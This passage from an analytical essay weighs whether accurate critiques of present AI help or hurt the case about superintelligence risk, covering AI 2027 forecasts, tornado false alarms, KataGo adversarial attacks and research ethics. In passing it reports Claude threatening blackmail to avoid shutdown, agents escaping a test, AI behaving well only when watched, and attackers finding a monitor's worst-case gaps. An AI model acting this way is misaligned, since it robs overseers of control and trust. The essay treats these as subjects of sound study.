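The worry would be unfounded, at least for critiques like the one tested, if the critique group matched the control group to within that margin on danger, trust and money, both immediately and a month later. This would hold even if the critique made people expect superintelligence to arrive later, because that change could be justified. If these measures fell clearly in the critique group but not among people who also read the scope statement, the worry would be real, but one sentence could address it.

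An experiment on the public would not settle how officials react. The organisers could repeat it with people who advise lawmakers, but would struggle to recruit thousands of them. With 200 in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment could detect a large loss of concern but could not rule out a small one.

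## Can accurate criticism of present AI help the long-term case?

Such an experiment would measure only how critiques affect readers, not whether they improve the forecasts and arguments of people who worry about superintelligence. Critiques could do that in two ways. Critics might stop these people from predicting disaster by dates that then pass without incident, since failed predictions make later warnings harder to believe. Critics also find failures that suggest people have less control over AI than they think.

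### What a missed date costs

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, fears that some people in AI safety are heading for a boy-who-cried-wolf moment. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, she expects others to say that the people who predicted it made fools of themselves and that no one should listen to them again. She thinks this would be unfair to someone who gave 2027 only a 20% chance, but she still expects a serious loss of credibility, including for colleagues who never named an early date.

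Toner said this to Garrison Lovely, who interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety for MIT Technology Review in December 2025. The AI researcher David Krueger similarly told Lovely that if life still looks normal in 2027, people will feel that the whole worldview has been proved wrong. GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, and most of the people Lovely interviewed said they now expected dangerous AI slightly later than before. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Russell said the case for concern had never been about imminence, and Toner thought that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify many people working on safety.

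Marcus is less forgiving. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he complains that doomsday predictions drowned out calmer ones and gave AI companies more power than they deserve. He also wants to prepare for advanced AI and thinks even 10 to 20 years is not much time, but he says preparation has to start from a realistic view of what AI can do now.

The trust that a missed date should cost depends on how firmly the forecaster predicted it. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well informed or an alarmist, and that an alarmist's date has only a 5% chance of being right. The forecaster gives AGI even odds of arriving by a certain year, and it doesn't arrive. A well-informed forecaster would see this happen half the time and an alarmist 95% of the time, so the chance that the forecaster is well informed falls from 50% to:

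0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 34%

If the forecaster had given the date only a 20% chance, as in Toner's example, the figure would be 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46%, and the reader should hardly mind. But if the reader remembers the forecast as 95% certain, the figure is 5%. Most of the damage therefore comes from people treating an uncertain forecast as a nearly certain one.

Admitting a weakness in current AI is much safer than predicting a date for superintelligence. Someone who warns about superintelligence and also says that released models can't keep learning on the job loses no credibility when a reader sees a model fail to learn. If models later gain that ability, the mistake only makes the warning more urgent. But anyone can check whether a predicted date was missed, and opponents can prepare for it years ahead.

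### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The best-known date at risk comes from *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their medians were later. They have since added a note saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive.

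The most likely year for AGI to arrive can easily differ from the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

Many readers missed the difference. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, described the scenario as a claim that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. When the forecasters published new estimates around the start of 2026, newspapers reported a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with a new date in the early 2030s for AI that can program on its own. The forecasters objected, in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines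 forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that several such articles had compared their old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change.

Their median forecasts had moved, though. The table shows the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, and Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave AI a 50% chance of matching top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The April 2026 dates are approximate because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says only that both forecasts were about a year and a half earlier than before.

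| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 (Kokotajlo), July 2022 (Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Criticism helped push the dates back. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the team's forecasting model and "downlift", evidently METR's finding that month that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

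Then the forecast dates moved earlier again. The April update cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the strength of Claude Opus 4.6, and by August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) expected AGI slightly sooner still. The big change came on November 10, five days after METR published its findings from inside Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than employ the best humans in the world without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

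Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%. When they kept only the runs that matched the new figure, the model's median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The model may not be a good guide to what happens next, because its forecast had just missed badly and they couldn't settle why.

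The evidence is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report because it could have helped competitors. OpenAI published richer data two weeks later and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Lifland and his colleagues call the METR report their largest source, and several other people shortened their forecasts in response to it, so if the report is wrong, many of these forecasts are likely to be wrong too.

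Others are more cautious, which shows that people who worry about AI can criticise each other's dates without giving up the worry. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and equally bad if it has no fallback for a later one. A Redwood Research author had earlier criticised Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author expected events to clearly refute the prediction by the middle of that year, but still expected very impressive AI.

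*AI 2027* has therefore not failed, and nobody can say whether it will until 2027 is over. If a superhuman researcher arrives that year, the critics of 2025 will have helped move Lifland's date in the wrong direction. They were still right to point out errors in the model, but correcting one error can make a forecast less accurate if other errors were cancelling it out. If companies or governments slow AI down, the forecast will go untested, and opponents may call it a failure anyway.

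Forecasters have also often been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, probably the most influential AGI forecast of the early 2020s, centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of its assumptions held up but that its date no longer seems plausible. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. If critics share the blame for false alarms they fail to prevent, they should also share the blame for false reassurance.

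### What false alarms do to tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, in which no confirmed tornado appears in the warned area at the warned time. Studies conflict on whether false alarms make people stop heeding warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for how strong and frequent the tornadoes were and how much warning people had. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a real warning about what they had done, to avoid relying on old memories or hypothetical questions. The proportion of false alarms in a county helped predict whether people took protective action but, oddly, not how common they thought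 false alarms were. This may be partly because no official tells the public when a warning has turned out to be false.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The proportion of false tornado alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who pay attention to warnings also notice when they're wrong. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. These counties are the closest match to the case of superintelligence, since nobody has yet seen a warning about it come true.

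Missing a real danger also lowers trust. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Joseph Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes a similar pattern for volcanoes. Thousands of people evacuated the area around La Soufrière in the Caribbean in 1976, and the volcano did not erupt as feared, but later reviewers judged the evacuation justified. Officials who failed to warn people before deadly eruptions elsewhere faced lasting criticism.

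How officials explain a warning seems to matter as much as whether it comes true. Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, though this does not extend to repeated false alarms. The volcano researchers add that people lose trust fastest when they hear a warning as a yes-or-no prediction, so they suggest presenting it as a raised level of risk, as fire services do with fire-danger ratings. The equivalent for AI would be to publish a probability for each year and explain every change. The *AI 2027* forecasters mostly do this, although their title gives a single year.

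The comparison with tornadoes probably understates the danger of a failed AI forecast. Everyone knows that tornadoes exist, so a false alarm only makes people doubt the forecaster, whereas an uneventful 2027 could make them doubt that superintelligence is possible at all. Taking shelter also takes only a few minutes, while governments that paused AI development because of a false alarm might give up billions of dollars and be much less willing to pause again.

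### Should skeptics be in the room?

In Tech Policy Press, Eryk Salvaggio, the artist who described AI skeptics apologising for their doubts, argues for including them because one of the biggest risks of AGI comes from believing in it. If experts keep saying that chatbots are a few years from superhuman intelligence, people will assume that today's versions are reliable enough for jobs they can't do. When a system behaves badly, calling this a system failure makes people trust it less, while calling it a scheming machine makes it sound powerful, and perhaps more worth buying.

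Skeptics could also raise topics that others at these meetings prefer to avoid. Salvaggio says nobody at an AGI conference wants to discuss the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design outpaced its safety and led to important changes in how companies build cars. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, worries about what governments will have done by the time a promised date passes, such as moving money from education and clean energy to AI. Donovan is criticising people who promise superintelligence rather than those who warn of it, but a warning that it is months away also makes the promise more believable.

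Some of Salvaggio's views have aged badly. In October 2025 he called AI "hopelessly stupid" and attributed many of its apparent improvements to better presentation. That position is hard to maintain now that AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A meeting that included only skeptics of this kind would get bad advice about what AI can do. Williams describes a more useful kind, the "responsible" skeptic, who accepts that AI is improving quickly and doesn't assume that human abilities are beyond machines, but doubts that superintelligence will come soon or change everything at once. Williams says such a skeptic has to admit that the other side might be right. He also points out that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well, so skeptics have something to learn from these meetings too.

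### A champion that loses to beginners' tricks

Critics help the long-term case modestly by guarding against false alarms. They would help it much more if the failures they found were evidence that advanced AI will be hard to control. The best example comes from the board game Go.

KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength by leading it into terrible blunders, even though human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. Giving KataGo much more time to search for each move helped, but the attacker still won most games. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a good amateur player, learned to exploit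 it without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program online.

KataGo's developers then tried to fix the problem. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, training a new attacker to try to beat each one.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against newer and newer attackers | 81% |
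| Building the program on a different kind of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against the old attacks, but none stopped a new one. Go should have been an easy case, because its rules are fixed, the programs are extremely strong and the researchers already knew about the weakness.

KataGo had the goal its developers intended, which was to win, but it played badly in unusual positions. The results therefore don't bear on whether AI will want things that people don't. They do show that a system can perform very well on average and still fail badly in the worst case, and that more ability doesn't automatically close the gap. Companies train AI models to refuse dangerous requests and use other AI models to watch for misbehaviour. If a capable AI were looking for a way past such a monitor, its success would depend on the monitor's worst-case performance.

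The same results could reassure people who fear superintelligence, since it might also have blind spots that humans could use to stop it. But the attacker found KataGo's blind spots by playing a huge number of games against a copy that did not learn from its losses, and people are unlikely to get that much practice against a superintelligence.

### Shallow now, dangerous later

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, also cite KataGo. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that one can still see "a shallowness" in AI's intelligence. The book's online supplement, *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, lists KataGo alongside several LLM failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in loops while playing a simple Pokémon game. Models that can read images struggled with clock faces and calendars that most ten-year-olds can handle. In an old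 riddle, a surgeon can't operate on a boy because he is her son. When researchers reworded it to remove the trick, LLMs still gave the trick answer.

A critic could publish the same list as proof that superintelligence is a fantasy. Yudkowsky and Soares combine it with a warning of extinction, roughly as follows:

1. Today's AI is shallow, which is one reason ChatGPT isn't going to kill anyone's family tomorrow.
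2. It is also brilliant in places, such as Olympiad mathematics. Its strengths and weaknesses don't match human ones because it works very differently from a human mind.
3. The field is making progress, and nobody knows how long the shallowness will last.
4. Training doesn't let developers choose what an AI will end up wanting.
5. When the shallowness goes, the result will be a very capable AI with goals that nobody chose.

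This is consistent, and it greatly weakens a critique that only lists blunders, since Yudkowsky and Soares already agree with that critique. They are right that shallowness can disappear quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a Pokémon game in May 2025, with some help from extra software, months before the book came out.

But the list gives little support to the fourth step, on which the warning depends. A model that misreads a clock lacks an ability that better training will probably supply. The mistake doesn't show that developers can't control the model. The odd pattern of failures does suggest that we should be careful about predicting AI's behaviour from our own, but it takes a separate argument to show that an AI would have goals that lead it to kill everyone.

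If a failure shrinks as AI becomes more capable, it probably came from a lack of ability and will need no separate fix. The agents that attacked Hugging Face failed in a different way, because breaking out of a test took skill, and a more skilful agent with the same habits would be harder to stop. KataGo's weakness falls between the two, since it is a failure of ability but persisted at a superhuman level and might affect the tools people use for control. Marcus's view of LLMs as a dress rehearsal is most convincing for failures like KataGo's and the Hugging Face agents'.

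### Could anything refute the concern?

Advocates who cite both the proofs AI produces and the blunders it makes as reasons for alarm face the obvious objection that their claim can't be tested. If strength and weakness both make the danger greater, no finding could count against it.

Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the advocate does with each finding. The chance of a catastrophe is the product of two others:

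P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes capable enough) × P(people lose control, if it does)

Suppose an advocate puts these at 60% and 30%, for a combined probability of 18%. A major mathematical proof by an AI might raise the first to 70% and the combined probability to 21%. A failed attempt to defend KataGo might raise the second. The advocate can consistently count both as bad news because they affect different estimates. But a good critique of LLMs should lower the first estimate, perhaps to 50%, and the combined probability to 15%. An advocate who is alarmed both when AI can't read a clock and when it learns to is not reasoning from the evidence.

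The advocate's possible future estimates also have to average out to the present one, as the skeptic's did in the Forecasting Research Institute's example. If the advocate sees a 40% chance of another serious escape next year, and such an escape would raise the estimate from 18% to 24%, then a year without one has to lower it to 14%:

0.4 × 24% + 0.6 × 14% = 18%

Yudkowsky and Soares are open to the complaint in one respect. They don't say how long the shallowness will last, so no quiet year can prove them wrong. This spares them the embarrassment that Toner expects for people who named 2027, but it also makes their warning harder to check. The *AI 2027* forecasters risked that embarrassment by making a prediction that could be checked, and they deserve some credit for it.

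Several possible findings would count against the long-term concern, or at least part of it:

| Finding | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| AI's abilities stop growing for several years, despite continued spending | Superintelligence from present methods, and short timelines |
| AI does most AI research, but progress doesn't speed up much | A sudden jump to superintelligence |
| A defended system holds up against new attackers with plenty of time and money | The claim that developers can't make AI reliable in the worst case |
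| More capable agents break rules less often, even when they have a good chance of getting away with it | The claim that control gets harder as ability grows |
| Weaker AI monitors keep catching much stronger AI | The claim that people can't supervise something smarter than themselves |

None of these alone would settle the matter, and the first two concern timing more than danger. The concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study have already committed to a test of this kind, on whether AI can evade shutdown.

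The fourth finding is the hardest to establish, because an AI might behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. This is a real problem, but an advocate who rejected every good result because of it would again have a claim that nothing could refute. Researchers can avoid this by deliberately giving a model a hidden goal and asking others to find it. When Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of four teams found the goal. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's inner workings and training data.

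## What should the author of an accurate critique do?

The report on Anthropic's hidden-goal exercise would have been less useful if it had left out the team that failed. Someone who finds a real weakness in today's AI must also decide what to report, and may fear that readers will take the finding as reassurance about superintelligence. The author could publish it without mentioning the long term, add a scope statement saying what it does not show, change its emphasis or timing, or withhold it.

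### Withholding the result

Leaving one accurate critique unpublished may seem a small loss if it keeps up support for work that could prevent a catastrophe. Other experts have reasoned this way. *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) quotes the economist Dani Rodrik on colleagues who discuss the drawbacks of trade agreements freely in seminars but omit them in public, so as not to give "ammunition to the barbarians".

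But silence rarely keeps a weakness secret, because other people test the same systems. Suppose ten other teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding it within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The first author then loses the chance to explain the finding, and whoever explains it instead may do so badly. If readers also learn of the concealment, they will have good reason to distrust the author's warnings. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) observes that trust erodes when people suspect someone is keeping information from them "for their own good".

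If an accurate critique is withheld, people go on relying on the faulty system. Hospitals needed to know that their sepsis tool missed two thirds of cases, whatever that implied about superintelligence. Safety researchers also need to know about weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues could test defences for the Go program KataGo because an earlier team had published its attack.

Publishing an accurate critique can still damage a field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) recounts how the psychologist Herb Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, and at first hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimps. Terrace then studied recordings of the lessons and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. After he published this, funders abandoned research on ape language. That was a heavy loss for the field, but the research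 had rested on bad evidence. Concern about superintelligence does not depend on today's AI having no weaknesses, so an honest account of those weaknesses should not discredit it.

### Being effective and being honest

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the author's difficulty in a 1989 magazine interview. He said scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but also want to prevent disasters. Preventing disasters takes public support and therefore media coverage, and the media prefer simple, dramatic statements. Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped "that means being both."

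Critics often left out that last sentence. Julian Simon's *Resources and Population* (1996) omitted it and also began the quotation with words Schneider had never said, that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Simon, an economist who thought most environmental warnings were wrong, admitted the error to the editor. Schneider complained that even the corrected version was misleading.

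Schneider's wording was partly to blame for this, because "We have to offer up scary scenarios" sounds like advice on its own. But he rejected exaggeration, and his remedies mostly involve telling people more. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and longer articles and books for anyone who wants the details. He also wanted scientists to say which of their probabilities were subjective, and to make clear that what to do about a risk is a choice about values. The bind is about what to fit into a short interview, and it does not excuse hiding a result.

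### How much evidence does a claim need?

The philosopher Richard Rudner also argued, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), that the consequences of a mistake must affect what scientists assert. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug is free of a deadly poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

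The idea is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that asserting a claim does harm A if it is false, that failing to assert it does harm B if it is true, and that the probability of its being true is p. Asserting it does less expected harm when (1 − p)A is less than pB, or:

p > A/(A + B)

If asserting a false claim is as bad as leaving out a true one, the claim only needs to be more likely true than false. If a false assertion would be nineteen times worse, the claim needs a probability above 95%.

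In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. One of her cases was whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting every doubtful slide as cancer leads to more false alarms, and counting none leads to more missed dangers. People who test AI make similar decisions when they judge whether a nearly correct answer is a failure.

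Inductive risk is a good reason to demand more evidence for some claims about AI. If a company reads that no model can get past a certain safety monitor, it might stop using other protections, so an author should be very sure of this claim before publishing it. But Rudner and Douglas were writing about the harm of being wrong. If an author fears that readers will misunderstand a true result, more evidence would make the result more certain but wouldn't prevent the misunderstanding.

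Unequal standards can also distort a whole field. If people who worry about superintelligence wanted 95% confidence before reporting a weakness but only 60% before reporting a danger, their published evidence would be more alarming than the evidence they had collected. Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability is also a judgment that could be wrong. He was right, but an author can still make the judgment easier to check by publishing the raw counts and the borderline cases. Douglas later argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must never replace evidence.

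### Can openness mislead people?

The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), comes closer to defending concealment. John denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, lays out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

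1. Non-experts accept a scientific claim because they trust scientific standards and believe that scientific institutions enforce them.
2. Many non-experts have a false picture of how good science works. For example, they may think scientists should never be dogmatic, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters before there is enough evidence for it.
3. Showing such people how scientists really work can make them reject a claim that meets the standards.
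4. Admitting uncertainty can do the same, because people may mistake it for incompetence.
5. Scientists may therefore sometimes "well-lead" an audience, which means saying something inaccurate that brings people to a true belief.

John imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf but shouts that a pack is attacking. The townspeople come running, and they are right to believe that the sheep are in danger.

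His real example is "Climategate". In 2009, shortly before a climate summit, leaked emails showed climate scientists discussing a "trick" to "hide the decline" and ways to keep papers they disliked out of a major report. According to Moore, the emails revealed nothing like fraud, and most of the scandal came from people who had a misleading image of how scientists work. *Lying increases trust in science* supports part of John's argument. It concludes that openness about good news raises trust in science and openness about bad news lowers it. Despite its title, the paper treats this as a problem and recommends teaching people that science is fallible.

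Moore replies that well-leading cannot work if the audience knows about it, and that it is likely to backfire on experts whom people already distrust. That is a serious drawback for people who warn about superintelligence, since opponents already call them doomers. Moore also thinks distrust can be useful. For example, AIDS activists who challenged how researchers ran clinical trials may have helped improve the science. And most people judge experts with the help of journalists, elected representatives or campaign groups, who can learn enough to tell a real scandal from a misunderstanding.

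Figdor adds that scientists now compete with many other sources for the public's belief, and that openness is a way to earn it. She also finds a tension in John's view. He condemns "wishful speaking" (making poorly established claims to achieve some goal other than knowledge) because it treats people's beliefs as mere tools. Figdor argues that well-leading does the same. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position.

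Even if John is right about climate science, his argument doesn't carry over to AI. Climate scientists had a well-supported consensus to lead people towards, but researchers have no such consensus on superintelligence. An author who hid a weakness to keep people worried would be leading them towards a personal opinion, which is very close to wishful speaking. John (2021) later lists duties that plausibly bind all speakers, including not lying and not causing unnecessary harm. Hiding a fault from people who depend on the system could easily cause such harm.

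So neither Schneider's bind nor inductive risk nor John's argument permits an author to hide a true result about AI because the public might draw the wrong conclusion. An author may have good reason to withhold the working details of an attack that criminals could copy, but can still say that the attack exists and why the details are missing.

### Changing the emphasis or timing

Authors can't avoid some control over emphasis and timing, because they have to choose an opening sentence and a publication date. Moore's objection to well-leading suggests asking whether a plan for either would still work if readers knew about it. An author can admit to waiting while a company fixed a security flaw, or while the team repeated the test on a newer model, but would probably not want to admit to waiting until a parliament had voted on an AI safety bill.

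Long delays also make critiques misleading. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, sampled ten 2021 conference papers that analysed language models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. Models can change a great deal in that time. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model called DeBERTa got 96%.

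Other authors also cite old findings without their dates. Marcus's 2018 list included an experiment in which a distracting sentence caused question-answering systems to make mistakes. Bowman found later papers citing that experiment as evidence about current systems. By 2019, however, a newer model had scored 69 and 77 on two versions of the test, compared with 39 and 50 for the best of the original systems.

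An author can lose readers' trust by stressing AI's weaknesses or by playing them down. Bowman warns researchers who worry about biased AI against stressing its limits to discourage companies from using it. A company that sees the system working well for its purposes will stop trusting those researchers, and may then ignore an accurate warning about bias. An author who plays down AI's weaknesses to keep people worried about superintelligence would likewise lose the trust of readers who see a chatbot make mistakes every day.

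### Should the author mention the long term?

It is often fine to publish an accurate critique without mentioning superintelligence. A note for programmers about a model mishandling one file format doesn't need to discuss human extinction, and an expert on such a fault may know little about superintelligence. The best reason to say more is that some misreadings are easy to foresee. If a paper's title says that AI cannot reason, some readers will draw conclusions about superintelligence, and a clarifying sentence could make that less likely.

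A scope statement has to be accurate too. "This tells us nothing about long-term risk" would often be false, because a design flaw in LLMs is a good reason to expect dangerous AI later, especially for someone with a very short timeline. The statement also shouldn't have to say that the author takes extinction seriously, which would be another of the ritual apologies that Salvaggio described. An author who dismisses the long-term risk can still truthfully write, "We did not test whether people could control a more capable system."

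An author who qualifies a claim seems to lose little trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one on the BBC News website. When a report gave a numerical range as well as a single figure, people trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Vague verbal warnings that a figure might be wrong reduced trust more.

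In a companion to his paper on politicized skepticism, Seth Baum considered how to correct mistakes in advance. False beliefs linger in memory even after people accept a correction, so it is better to prevent them, according to *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs. Where prevention fails, Baum suggests warning people about a mistake before they encounter it and explaining in detail why it is wrong.

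An experiment on climate change supports both suggestions. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. This raised people's estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points, but a misleading petition erased almost all of the gain. Warning people beforehand that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain, and also explaining what was wrong with the petition preserved about two thirds. Nobody seems to have tested whether a scope statement works similarly for AI. If it does, an author should deny that the result makes superintelligence safe and also give a reason, such as "developers may be able to fix this with different training".

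Some of Baum's other proposals are riskier, such as damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation about superintelligence, and legal requirements like those a court imposed on tobacco companies. Both would require someone to decide which claims are false. The evidence on smoking was conclusive, but informed people still disagree about superintelligence, and the threat of punishment could silence honest critics. His comparison with television weather presenters is more helpful. Viewers trust them on climate change although their expertise is in short-term weather, and readers may similarly trust any AI researcher on superintelligence. Authors can say which of their claims fall within their expertise.

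### What happens to a qualification

*Lessons from a Chimp* shows that a scope statement can fail. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its makers don't share. They objected that many studies relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. They explain in the introduction, but not in the abstract, that they do not mean to dismiss the risk and want better methods because they take it seriously. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks then claimed the paper showed that these tests rest on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". "Flawed methodology" is a fair, if sweeping, summary, but Sacks also accused the researchers of seeking headlines. A clearer abstract might not have stopped him, but it would have given reporters something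 to quote in reply.

Alarming results also lose their qualifications in news coverage. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Researchers had deliberately closed off its other options, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, said they had made this extremely prominent. Transformer found that most of the coverage did not emphasise it.

Journalists can cut any qualification, as the Financial Times did with Brundage's remark about rapid progress, but authors can make this harder. Schneider's qualification was easy to cut because it came in a separate sentence at the end, as did much of Ngo's in 2018. METR did better in July 2025, when it reported the 19% slowdown among 16 programmers using AI. The paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025),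 is hard to shorten misleadingly because it gives both the date of the tools and the kind of programmer. The introduction adds that the results do not imply that future models will fail to help, even in the same setting. Yet METR's own announcement, which Willison quotes, included the blunt summary "AI makes them slower".

Exaggeration in the news often starts with press offices. In a 2014 BMJ study, Sumner and colleagues compared British university press releases on health with the resulting news stories. When a press release contained exaggerated advice to readers, 58% of the stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that authors should check their own announcements before blaming reporters.

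### A worked example

Suppose that in October 2026 a researcher tests an AI agent called Q, which its developer released in August. The agent and all the figures are invented. Q runs 200 simulated office projects, and halfway through each one a supplier changes its terms so that the original plan no longer works. Q notices in 60 projects and carries on regardless in the other 140. That is a failure rate of 70%, with a 95% margin of error of:

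1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 6 percentage points

The researcher can write this up as four separate claims.

| Subject | Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The failure | Q missed the change in 140 of 200 projects | Measured; the rate for similar projects is probably between 64% and 76% |
| The system and date | This was the August 2026 version of Q, tested in October. It is among the best public agents, and nobody designed the projects to trick it | Certain about the version and date; about 90% that Q is among the best |
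| The forecast | The best public agent will still miss most such changes at the end of 2027 | 35%, a judgment |
| The bearing on long-term risk | An agent that can't tell when its plan has failed is easier to stop, but the test does not show that people could control a more capable one | The author's estimate of the chance of losing control by 2029 falls from 10% to 9%, and the estimate for the century hardly changes; both are judgments |

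The second row follows a rule Bowman proposed for reporting failures. Authors should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone built the test to trick it or a similar model. The last point matters because a model will score zero on a test made up entirely of questions it gets wrong, however capable it is.

A colleague could accept the first two rows and reject the others. Someone who thinks the weakness comes from the basic design of LLMs might put the forecast at 90%, and someone who dismisses the long-term risk might start the last estimate at 0.1%, but they would still agree about what happened in the test.

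A headline about this study might read "AI can't cope with change, study finds, easing superintelligence fears". That generalizes from one agent to "AI" and turns failing 70% of the time into "can't". The present tense drops the date and implies that the weakness will last, although the author thought it probably wouldn't. "Easing superintelligence fears" turns a fall of one percentage point into general reassurance. "Study finds" makes all of these claims sound as well supported as the count of 140 failures.

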